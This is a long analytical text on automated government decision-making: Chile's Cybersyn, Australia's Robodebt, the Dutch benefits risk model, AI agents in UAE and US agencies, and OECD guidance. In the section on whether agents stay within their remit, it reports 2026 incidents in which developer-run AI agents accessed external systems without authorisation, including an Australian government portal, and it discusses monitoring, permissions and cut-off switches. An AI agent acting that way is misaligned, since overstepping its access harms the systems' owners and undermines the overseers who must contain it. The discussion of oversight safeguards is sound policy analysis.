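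The operations room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, three months late. Beer admitted that it was not "running the Chilean economy", and the links to the rest of the system were still missing. In an unpublished report that April, he complained that the government was not using the technology as he had envisaged. Chile never completed the system (Medina, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, 2011).

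A few days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace, though nobody knows exactly why. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces bombed the palace and took power. Allende died, and the project ended with his government. Flores spent three years as a political prisoner.

### Local autonomy or central surveillance

While the project was running, the Chilean opposition called it a new form of government surveillance that would lead to more state control and abuse. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes a tool for "powerful men" to make decisions with data from the factory floor. (It also wrongly states that soldiers found the operations room inside the palace. The room was never moved there.) Others have interpreted the design in almost the opposite way. P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer’s Organizational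 Cybernetics* uses Beer's viable system model as a basis for anarchist organisation, and *The science of the unknowable* describes all his work as expressing the belief that nobody can dominate the world through knowledge.

Beer had good evidence that Cybersyn was designed to decentralise control. Each level was to receive its own warnings and only summary figures from the levels below. Workers' committees were to agree the measurements and recovery times, and a factory could add its own measurement without telling anyone what it stood for. After the October strike, Beer argued that workers should draw the models of their factories themselves because nobody knew the plants better. Allende had also made a point of asking whether the plans were decentralising and gave workers a say.

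Beer noticed that, in practice, some of the professionals he sent into factories looked down on the workers and did not always consult them as he had intended. Factories could choose how to organise themselves, but he treated sending daily figures to the national system as compulsory. He had wanted a small computer in each plant, but Chile could not afford any, so all the figures went through Santiago. The software was meant to discard the figures after analysing them, but in early 1972 the team arranged to keep them for the time being to compare them with the government's budget plan.

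Access to a factory's figures therefore depended largely on rules that people in Santiago had written and could change. Thomas applies a test from political philosophy to Allende's government and concludes that its leaders were not hostile to freedom or democracy. That seems fair, but a system built by one government can pass to another. The critics were probably right to worry about what Cybersyn could become, though wrong about what Beer was trying to build. Had it been finished, the generals would have inherited daily absenteeism figures for every state factory, which is roughly the data they would have needed to spot a strike.

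### A dial for public feeling

In March 1972 Beer proposed a separate project to connect citizens with the government. He argued that television let ministers address every household every day, while people could answer only through elections and a slow bureaucracy, and that pressure would build until it caused unrest. He disliked opinion polls and referendums because whoever writes the questions decides what people can say.

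Beer's alternative was the algedonic meter, a dial that a person could turn to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction without giving a reason. Groups of citizens would watch a political broadcast in official meeting places, with perhaps one meter for every three people. The meters' combined electrical signal would move a needle in the studio that both the politicians and the audience at home could see. Beer left one wall of the operations room blank for this system.

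Beer's son Simon built ten of the meters, and the team tested them on a lecturer with an audience of about fifteen friends from the project. The friends soon learned to rig the system and plotted to unsettle the lecturer by swinging the needle back and forth. The government fell before a planned factory trial took place. Beer worried most about time lags, since people may cheer a policy for months before its effects reach them.

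Beer's dial is also open to an objection from Ashby's law. If half the audience is delighted and half is furious, the needle stands in the middle, just as it would if nobody cared. A minister who sees it fall knows that people are unhappy but not whether they object to the price of bread or to the minister's tone, and so cannot tell which response to choose. Beer wanted to spare people from having to answer other people's questions, but his dial gave them no way to put their own point into words. Later software for gathering citizens' views allows this.

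## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands put computer systems into daily use to find people who had received more in benefits than the law allowed. Australia's federal government used its system, which Australians call Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. The Dutch benefits agency used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to choose which applications its staff should check, and in the same period the agency wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents. A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The Dutch parliament published the second of its two inquiries in February 2024.

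### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office had a record of what each employer had paid them over the year, and the Department of Human Services compared the two records. If the tax office's total was higher than the total a person had reported, the person might have hidden some earnings, or might have earned the money while not on benefits.

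Staff used to look into such differences and could ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt passed that job to recipients, who got letters asking them to explain the differences, sometimes for a year as far back as 2010–11. If they didn't answer, or no longer had the payslips, the system divided the year's income equally between the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, the scheme relied heavily on this step, called *income averaging*. No official had to establish what the person had earned in a given fortnight, so this was delegation and not just machine assistance.

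For example, a woman might spend the first half of the tax year on benefit with no income, then find a job, leave the benefit and earn A$26,000 in the second half. She would have earned nothing in the first 13 fortnights and A$2,000 in each of the last 13, but averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's income test. The real tests varied between benefits and over the years, so this example uses a simple one, in which a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to only A$50. She received A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each, or A$5,850 in total, although she actually owes nothing.

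Averaging can also go wrong for somebody who stays on benefit all year. Under the same test, a casual worker who earns A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to nothing and then A$500. Averaging treats the worker as earning A$1,000 each fortnight, which gives an entitlement of A$50 each time and a debt of A$400. If the worker instead earns A$400 and then nothing, the true entitlement is A$850 and averaging gives A$900, which is A$50 too much. The method is only reliable for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy, a blog about tax and welfare, that this excludes many people who don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging is particularly unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

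The same annual income can come from many patterns of work, and many of them produce no debt, so a difference between the two records is a good reason to ask the recipient about it. Robodebt treated the difference as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise. This reversed the burden of proof, since normally whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. Some internal legal advice went further and assumed that anyone with a debt calculated by averaging must have failed to report a change in income, a breach of the law for which the department could add a penalty. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

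### Five years of warnings

The scheme began as a way to save money. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and that nobody seems to have taken much interest in whether the scheme was legal.

LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, sets out the Commission's account of the first warning. In June 2014, Human Services described the scheme's main features in an internal minute but did not mention the law as an obstacle. In October it shared the idea with the Department of Social Services, which sought its own legal advice. The lawyers replied in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that anyone told Human Services this at the time. Cabinet then approved the scheme as a 2015–16 budget measure.

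Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was looking into the scheme in early 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026). Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many of the tribunal's first-tier decisions rejected averaging, but the scheme continued.

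People outside the department could overturn an automated debt decision in a single case, but for years none of them managed to overturn the rule behind it, because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions on social security, so other recipients couldn't cite them, and the department could accept a loss and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing important first-tier decisions and creating a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention.

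Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that income averaging alone could not support it. The same month, it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

It is less clear how much ministers and officials knew. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that Justice Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was breaking the law, and he remarked that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later, with far more documents, Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. They could both be right if the scheme began as a mistake and officials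 hid it once it had become embarrassing. Even so, the initial mistake would be hard to excuse, because one department's lawyers had objected in their advice of November 2014, before the launch.

### What Robodebt cost

Counts of victims differ because they include different groups. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), which is hostile to both main Australian parties, reports that the government unlawfully claimed nearly A$2 billion from at least 433,000 people, an average of more than A$4,000 each. The class action covered 648,000 people.

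Reports also give different figures for the 2021 settlement, some A$1.2 billion and others A$112 million. The larger figure includes debts that the government refunded or cancelled. The smaller one is the additional amount the government agreed to pay in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

That settlement came before the Royal Commission's findings, and in September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against it. The government agreed to a new deal worth up to A$548.5 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* lists A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.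 About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be around A$3,800. The scheme was supposed to save money, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch rule that a small gap could cost a whole year's benefit

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and about 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated. The benefits agency pays in advance, based on the parents' expected income and hours of care, and settles the account later, so any family whose plans change can end up owing money.

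Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), the lower house's inquiry report, starts its explanation of the scandal with the law. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the rules, parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the benefit for the whole year. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and could prove she had paid only €900 of her own €1,000 share could have to repay the full €12,000. The inquiry found that administrative judges went along with the agency too easily and gave too little attention to how its decisions affected people.

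The burden of proof shifted onto recipients in the Netherlands too, and the agency planned it. In its supervision plan for 2011, the agency said that it would question people less often beforehand and that more of them would have to object afterwards. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, told the inquiry that all her payments had stopped at once, without an explanation or a phone call.

The Dutch government, like Australia's, had financial motives. Budget cuts had left its benefits agencies short of money, and the inquiry describes "business cases" in which the money officials expected to recover from wrongly paid benefits gave them a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none.

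### What the Dutch model scored

In 2012 the agency decided to try to catch doubtful applications before paying them, and it chose the consultancy Deloitte to help. Managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. Five days later a television programme showed Bulgarians defrauding the Dutch benefit system, which caused an immediate political uproar. On 25 April senior officials decided to speed up the work. A team finished the model, tested it and put it into use over the long weekend of the king's inauguration, from 27 to 30 April. They wrote no description of the process and did not assess the effects on privacy.

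This looks like an example of Higgs's ratchet, because the emergency measure lasted more than six years. However, the agency had chosen the tool before the programme aired, so the uproar better explains why the agency hurried than why it chose that tool.

Every month, the model scored new applications for rent and childcare benefits, as well as changes to existing ones. Experienced staff picked the indicators. A statistical program then weighted them, using past applications that officials had judged right or wrong, and combined them into a single risk score. The indicators for rent benefit included how often people had moved, how much floor space each person had and whether the rent was divisible by ten. Those for childcare benefit included income and being single. Nobody tested beforehand whether the indicators predicted mistakes.

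Nationality entered in more than one way, and short accounts of the scandal tend to mix them up:

- The model asked whether an applicant was Dutch, and a "no" raised the score. The data protection authority established that it did this for childcare benefit at least from March 2016 to October 2018. A foreigner with a valid residence permit can claim the benefit, so the authority judged the question unnecessary and discriminatory.
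- The model also used the age of a person's citizen number. Someone aged 40 whose number is three years old has probably immigrated, so this indicator could stand in for nationality.
- Fraud investigators searched the agency's records by nationality, separately from the model. Those records also listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens as late as January 2020, which the agency had no legal reason to keep. The model itself distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch.

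In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these practices.

Deloitte also warned the agency about the model. A 2016 presentation noted that staff did not retrain it regularly and did not understand risk scores well, yet were using the scores for more and more purposes. The model was originally meant to find applications that were likely to contain mistakes, but staff also added its scores to reports of suspected abuse and used them to pick addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. The inquiry found that, in practice, the agency confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

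### What officials did with a high score

The model was used to select applications for review, not to determine who was entitled to a benefit. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who checked them against the law. The system therefore had, from the first day, the human review that later laws require for systems of this kind. However, new applicants got no money until the check was over, so the model's selection held up their payments before anyone had looked at their files.

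Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's study of these checks, counts almost 93,000 selected applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. This rate may overstate how well the model found errors, because a cut did not always mean that the application was wrong. In a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, staff sent 448 letters asking for evidence and got no reply or an incomplete one in 221 cases. The law required a reminder before the agency could stop the benefit, but staff sent only 71 reminders.

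Selected applicants filed only 3,700 formal objections, about one for every 25 applications. In the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 people who objected or asked for a review succeeded, so some of those who did neither would presumably have succeeded too.

Officials could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to a manual check. They did this to 233 of the 600 in the childcare sample. A label for "intent or gross negligence" was worse, because it could cost a family the right to a personal repayment plan. Nearly 12% of the selected childcare applications ended with that label, compared with less than 1% of the selected rent benefit applications. One likely reason is that in some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. The all-or-nothing rule made debts large, large debts made parents look dishonest, and the label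 then made the debts harder to pay off.

### Whether to blame the machine or the institution

Most parents harmed in the Dutch childcare scandal were not people the model had selected, which suggests that the model did not cause the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, and about 5,500 of them were later officially recognised as victims, out of tens of thousands of recognised victims in total.

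The agency's study compared the model with a much cruder method that staff also used, called "high benefit, high risk", which selected anyone who received more than €20,000 a year. The study sampled childcare cases from both. Excluding cases it had picked because the parents were already recognised as victims, 146 of the 500 people selected by the model turned out to be recognised victims, as did 145 of the 500 selected by the crude rule. It also found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. The agency was studying itself, though two outside professors checked the method, and the study did not assess whether any individual decision was right. Even so, the model seems unlikely to be mostly to blame if a threshold that anyone could apply by hand did about as much damage.

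The model still did harm. It led to more frequent checks on people without Dutch nationality, people on low incomes and single mothers, and being singled out for one's nationality harms people even when the check finds nothing. The crude rule also mainly hurt the poor, since parents with low incomes receive the largest benefits.

The case against automation is stronger in Australia than in the Netherlands. A clerk working through the files one at a time could not have reached 433,000 people so quickly, and might have noticed that a recipient was unemployed in the months concerned, although debts that a clerk calculated by averaging incomes would have been just as unlawful. The Royal Commission recommended consulting staff when new programmes are designed, evidently because it thought they had seen problems their managers had not. But staff who notice a problem may not be able to act on it.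 According to a 2009 memo, Dutch officials could tell something was wrong with certain cases but were not allowed to depart from their instructions.

In both countries, the institution did most to determine how badly people suffered. If Australia had kept its data matching but had staff investigate each difference, the computer would have produced a useful list of people to ask. If the Netherlands had kept its model but dropped the all-or-nothing rule, the mother who was €100 short would have faced a small correction. The discrimination would have remained, but far fewer families would have been ruined. Automation determined how many people Robodebt reached, and in the Netherlands the model helped determine who came under suspicion.

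Robodebt was also easier for outsiders to understand than the Dutch risk model. Anyone with a year's payslips could redo Robodebt's sums and find the mistake. The Dutch inquiry could not reconstruct how the risk model had worked, because the ministry could not supply the results of its runs. A learned model therefore makes it harder to hold a government to account afterwards. Robodebt's simplicity did not protect its victims, though. Lawyers, tribunal members and recipients all saw the error in the arithmetic, but the people with the power to stop the scheme continued it for four years.

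The Dutch agency last ran its model in November 2019 and formally abandoned it in July 2020. It still says it receives too many applications to check each by hand, and by the end of 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefit.

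## AI agents in government: the United Arab Emirates and the United States

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, whereas Robodebt and the Dutch risk model each did one fixed job. An agent assigned to renew a trade licence, for example, might look up the company's record, find that an insurance certificate has expired, ask the owner for a new one, take the payment and issue the licence, even though nobody programmed those steps in that order.

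In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government's work to AI agents. That year an American official said his department no longer had enough people to keep a human in the loop. Comparing the two countries is useful for assessing the argument from crisis, because the American agencies had lost staff, while the UAE's government was acting mostly out of ambition.

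### What the UAE has announced and what it runs

The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to use AI agents in government on 23 April 2026. According to the official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government has two years to move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

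The first four agents followed on 20 May, at a retreat for more than 400 officials. According to The National, one supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state, another helps check data in tax audits, and a "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who answer the public. The fourth manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems, so it may act on its own more than the others do. On this description, most of the work is machine assistance, and none of the agents decides anyone's tax bill or permit.

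The government was already using other agents by then. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the programme, told the retreat that his Ministry of Cabinet Affairs had around 140 AI assistants in operation, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many do more than simple tasks such as drafting letters.

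On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy for the programme and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words from March 2027. The state news agency WAM's account of the meeting, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), lists many targets but not the number of services that agents have taken over so far. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) reports that 17 technology partners joined FedAI two days after the meeting.

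Seven months into a two-year programme, the government had launched four agents that mainly help staff and was running around 140 assistants in one ministry. It had also approved a platform and reviewed a plan for a public assistant. This pace is not necessarily slow. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the country already had most of the computing power it needed, but that redesigning procedures and policies would be the hardest part and take several years.

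### How to count half a government

A ministry can convert 50% of its services in different ways. Suppose it offers 20 services and converts ten. In nine, an agent collects the documents and an official makes the decision. In the tenth, the renewal of a common permit, the agent decides alone. The ministry can report that it has converted 50% of its services, although agents decide alone in only 5% of them. But if that one permit accounts for 900,000 of the ministry's million cases a year, agents decide 90% of its cases alone.

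Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Ministries may also measure progress differently. In May the cabinet told each federal body to form a team under its own minister or head. Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations* reports that these teams set targets and choose the indicators of progress.

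Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explains the 50% target in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He says the government mapped all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, so the government is "not even looking at them". Setting the target at 50% left some margin.

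However, the mapping was not finished when the prime minister announced the target. Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* describes a later meeting at which officials were still mapping services and operations. The government may have made a rough survey first and a detailed one afterwards. If so, the detailed survey could show that less than 70% is suitable, which would be awkward for a ministry to report after the leadership had set the target. Zawya reports that the Presidential Court has set a higher target of 75% for its services, and that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has set the same target for its operations, services and specialised functions. The ministry also wants to spend less time preparing policies and legislation, work that is low-risk only if people still decide what goes into the laws.

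The accuracy targets are even harder to interpret. In May, Al Gergawi's plan called for complex decisions to become ten times as fast and 100% more accurate, but a ministry that gets 80% of its decisions right cannot double that share. The November strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, which has the same problem unless it means 90% fewer errors, so that 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions become two. The speed target is clearer and looks more modest than May's. The strategy aims to cut the time needed for operations and strategies by at least half, so a ten-day task would take at most five days. The May target would have cut it to one day, if both targets cover the same kind of work.

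### "Decides" or "enables"

In August, officials attended a workshop on using AI in policymaking and planning. Its core principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In WAM's Arabic report of the event, the term for the technology translates as "assisting artificial intelligence". The phrase in the November strategy is "models supported by Agentic AI".

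The evidence that the government retreated from machines that decide to machines that help is weak. The workshop was about policy and strategy, where any government would want to stress that people lead. In September, the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on its public website, still described systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". In April, the prime minister had called AI a partner that would "support decisions" in the same announcement that promised autonomous decision-making. The government has used both kinds of language all along, so the rules for particular services are a better guide than the slogans.

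Some of those rules are in a design guide that the government issued in August. The guide requires an agent to explain the steps to the customer, get the customer's approval before acting, and pass unusual cases to an employee along with everything the customer has already explained. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) reports that customers can also object or make corrections.

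These are good rules for an agent that acts on an applicant's behalf, but they protect people less when the agent acts for the state. A woman who asks an assistant to renew her residence permit can check the form before the assistant submits it, but approving the form gives her no say in whether the ministry grants the permit. If another agent makes that decision, her protection is the right to object afterwards, much as it was for Dutch students in 1986.

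Al Olama says an agent must not make a decision that affects someone's livelihood, which he calls "a red line", but that agents can have more autonomy in services such as some document renewals. A single service can involve both kinds of decision. Wrongly refusing to renew a foreign worker's permit could leave the worker without a job, even though renewing it on time changes nothing in the worker's life. One way to respect the limit would be to let agents approve applications but have them send every proposed refusal to an official. The tax-audit agent needs similar care, since Robodebt also began with a comparison of records.

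The government also plans to watch its agents closely. Every federal agent has to connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning. Both people and AI systems audit the logs, but machines will have to do most of this work. If 140 assistants each took 500 actions a day, they would produce 70,000 log entries a day. At one minute per entry, reading them all would take about 1,170 hours, or the full working day of about 167 people.

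A log also helps mainly after an agent has acted. Al Olama compares the permissions for agents to a bank's "maker and checker" rule, under which one employee prepares a payment and a second must approve it. That rule stops a mistake before it takes effect, but checking every payment brings back the delay that agents are supposed to remove. A government can require a second person's approval only for the riskiest actions and rely on logs for the rest. The protection then depends on how well officials sort the actions in advance.

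Ministers may have more control over AI agents than they had over human clerks, who never wrote down every step of their reasoning. Permit applicants gain much less from the tower unless they can see the logs of their own cases. Al Olama does accept that the institution that deploys an agent, rather than the software, is responsible for any harm to a citizen.

### Ambition as a motive

The April statement gives lower costs, higher productivity and faster services as the reasons for the plan. It does not describe a backlog, a shortage of staff or a loss of public trust. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* reports that Al Gergawi also cited a national economic target of 3 trillion dirhams by 2031, and that Al Olama argued early adopters would lead in global competitiveness. The programme continues a policy that started with online services in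 2001 and under which the country appointed a minister for AI in 2017.

The UAE has money and long experience of digital services, yet it has gone further with AI agents than most governments under strain. This counts against the argument from crisis as a general explanation. A defender of the argument might say the UAE is under strain too, because Al Gergawi wants 80,000 federal employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000, and no government could easily hire the difference. But by that standard every ambitious government is under strain, and no case could contradict the argument.

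Competition between states explains the programme better, and it could lead other countries to adopt agents without any crisis. Ranjan expects the UAE's Gulf neighbours to feel they have to match it.

Officials within the government compete too. The leadership will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the technology. Training counts towards promotion, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each give an award for their three best AI agents. A director who decides that a service is too risky to convert may be protecting the public, but will look slow. Officials therefore have a career reason to judge a doubtful service safe, much as officials in the Dutch benefits agency had a financial reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

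The plan has some safeguards. The rollout is supposed to proceed in phases, after assessments of performance and impact, and the strategy sets an accuracy target. Al Olama also says that the government judges success by people's quality of life more than by productivity. Much depends on who can put a service into the excluded 30% and keep it there. If the minister in charge of converting services also decides which ones are exempt, the exemption offers little protection.

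The goal of tenfold capacity also makes it harder for people to lead. With ten times as many cases, an employee who now spends 20 minutes on each would have two, too little to examine most of them properly. People could still lead by setting rules and studying samples, but multiplying output this way causes the same shortage of human attention that budget cuts cause in other governments.

### American agencies with fewer people

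The General Services Administration manages buildings and purchasing for the American federal government. *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, an opinion article from Savage Minds, says the agency announced plans in April 2026 to automate a million hours of work a year, having cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. The article gives both figures second-hand.

A million hours is roughly a year's work for 500 full-time employees. An agency that shrank from 10,000 people to 6,000 would lose about eight million hours a year, so the automation would replace about one lost hour in eight. The agency would have to drop the rest of the work, pay contractors to do it, or ask more of the remaining staff.

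The agency lost staff before it announced the automation, which fits the argument from crisis. But the government chose to make the cuts that caused the shortage. If it made them partly because it expected software to replace the staff, the plan to automate helped cause the shortage. Chin and colleagues listed this kind of cut among the ways organisations become dependent on AI.

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October that such cuts had left it without the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted the tools to do the work "and then report back to us". This was one official's view, and he spoke as a specialist in IT security, so he may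 have been thinking more of computer networks than of decisions about farmers.

Rojas would give each agent a minimal role and privileges, so that an agent that sorts invoices can't also pay them. He would let agents run without a person only if the agency had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the internet. He also relied on continuous monitoring and on zero-trust security, in which a network checks every request, even from a user or program already inside it.

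All of these limit how much damage an agent can do and help staff notice when it behaves strangely. They are much less useful against an agent that does its permitted job badly. Suppose an agent has authority to reject farm loans and misreads one rule. It could turn down 300 eligible farmers without touching a system outside its permissions, so a security monitor would not flag the error. Someone who knows the loan rules would have to check a sample of refusals to find it. That again takes staff, though far fewer than checking every case.

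Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite side at the same conference. He favoured humans in the loop and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. His argument is about responsibility and Rojas's is about resources, so both could be right if an agency owes the public a human check but can't provide one. The agency would then have to process fewer cases, hire more people, or keep the agent out of that work.

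Other speakers were more concerned with preparation than with keeping a human in the loop. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was already building ways to apply policies and financial rules to its AI systems, because doing so later would be "like herding cats". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. Staff at the Library of Congress propose more AI experiments than the team supporting them can take on.

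Rojas called for national regulation and said he "kind of" disagreed with what he described as the administration's wish to give AI companies free rein.

Two of the speakers described how much time AI saves. Croghan said AI had helped his institute, where research often fails, get to the point of failure in days instead of months. Gray Barrett, who works on AI training at the State Department, estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That is useful, but it is only 5% of a 40-hour week, far too little to make up for the loss of two employees in five. Agents are more complex tools than chatbots and might save more time.

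### Whether agents stay within their remit

Giving an agent a minimal role protects an agency only if the agent keeps to that role. In several incidents in 2026, agents run by AI developers accessed external computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal.

Developers know their models better than any customer does, and they choose the conditions in which they run them. If they can't always keep an agent within its limits, a permit office that buys the same model should not expect to do so by writing better instructions. An instruction to use only the permits database works as long as the agent follows it. Giving the agent a password for that database and nothing else is more dependable, because the limit holds even when the agent tries something different. This can still fail if the agent finds a security flaw or someone else's password, which is why Rojas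 wants several barriers.

The incidents do not show how often this would happen in ordinary office work. Developers test agents on unusual and difficult tasks, and an agent that renews permits may seldom need anything outside the systems it is allowed to use. But governments handle so many tasks that even rare failures add up. If agents exceeded their authority once in every 100,000 tasks, a government that gave them ten million tasks a year would have 100 such cases annually.

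Each case is harder to contain because agents act quickly. Yalda Aoukar, an investor who spoke on the same panel as Al Olama, asked what happens when an agent acts before a human has a real chance to intervene. A control tower that records a breach in full helps investigators, but the agency also needs a program that can cut the agent off automatically, and people need to decide beforehand when it should do so.

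An agency that relies on a developer's model also has to plan for losing it. After an incident, the developer might withdraw the model or the agency might want to stop using it, and staff would then have to do the work another way. The UAE plans to run at least 90% of its agents and models on secure government infrastructure. This would give the government more control over its data and make it harder for a foreign company to switch a system off. It would not make the models more likely to stay within their limits, and a ministry that had lost the ability to process permits by hand would still find it hard to shut the system down.

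The Australian case also matters for governments that have no agents of their own, because a state that refuses to let agents make its decisions may still have to defend its websites against agents run by others.

### The OECD's guidance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a general framework for AI in government, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. It has three parts. *Enablers* are what a government needs before it can use AI well, such as good data, skilled staff and sensible purchasing. *Guardrails* are rules, transparency, risk management and oversight. *Engagement* means involving citizens and civil servants, and working with other countries. The framework advises governments to match precautions to the risk, experiment, and assess and audit the effects.

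For an agent that renews permits, an enabler would be an accurate register of permit holders. A guardrail might be a rule that the agent can't refuse anyone, and a monthly audit of what it approves. Engagement would include asking the clerks which cases usually go wrong, as the Robodebt commission also recommended.

Agents need further guidance because they act over longer periods and people direct them less. In September 2026, an OECD working group of government officials addressed this in *Governing with agentic AI*. It uses an OECD definition of agentic systems as several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives with minimal human supervision. A person sets the goal and boundaries but does not direct each step.

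On that definition, "human leads, AI enables" and "decides, executes" can describe the same system. A minister who sets an agent's goal is leading, and the agent can still decide a thousand cases in a morning. The slogan would commit the UAE to human decisions only if it also specified which decisions people have to make. Ranjan suggests specifying this in advance by sorting decisions into those that a machine can make alone, those that a person must review and those that people must lead.

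The working group's members agree that agents could bring value to public services, and that the technology is developing faster than its safeguards. They do not speak for the OECD or its member countries. They expect agents to develop differently across countries because laws and administrative traditions differ, which makes a single detailed rulebook unlikely.

A separate OECD study from the same month looked at organisations that already use or test agents, including public institutions. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior, in its report on the study, *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo* ("From Copilot to Co-worker"), says that agents handle documents and databases and help with administrative work, while businesses are still working out how much to delegate to them. The newspaper points out that a chatbot can explain how to update a database, whereas an agent with the right permissions can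 update it. The working group published its post on 25 September, four months after the UAE launched its first agents.

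## Machine-assisted targeting in war

Most of the work that the UAE is giving to AI agents could wait until the next morning. Military targeting is more urgent, because a missile launcher that a drone has just filmed may drive away within minutes, before an officer decides whether to strike it. To speed up targeting, the United States uses the Maven Smart System, a software platform that helps its forces find and strike targets.

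During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, America had too few analysts to watch all the video its drones filmed, and some was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, an American think tank. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to review the video with software. Speed was also a goal from the start. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, was worried about a possible war with China and wanted American forces to act faster than an enemy could think, as Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

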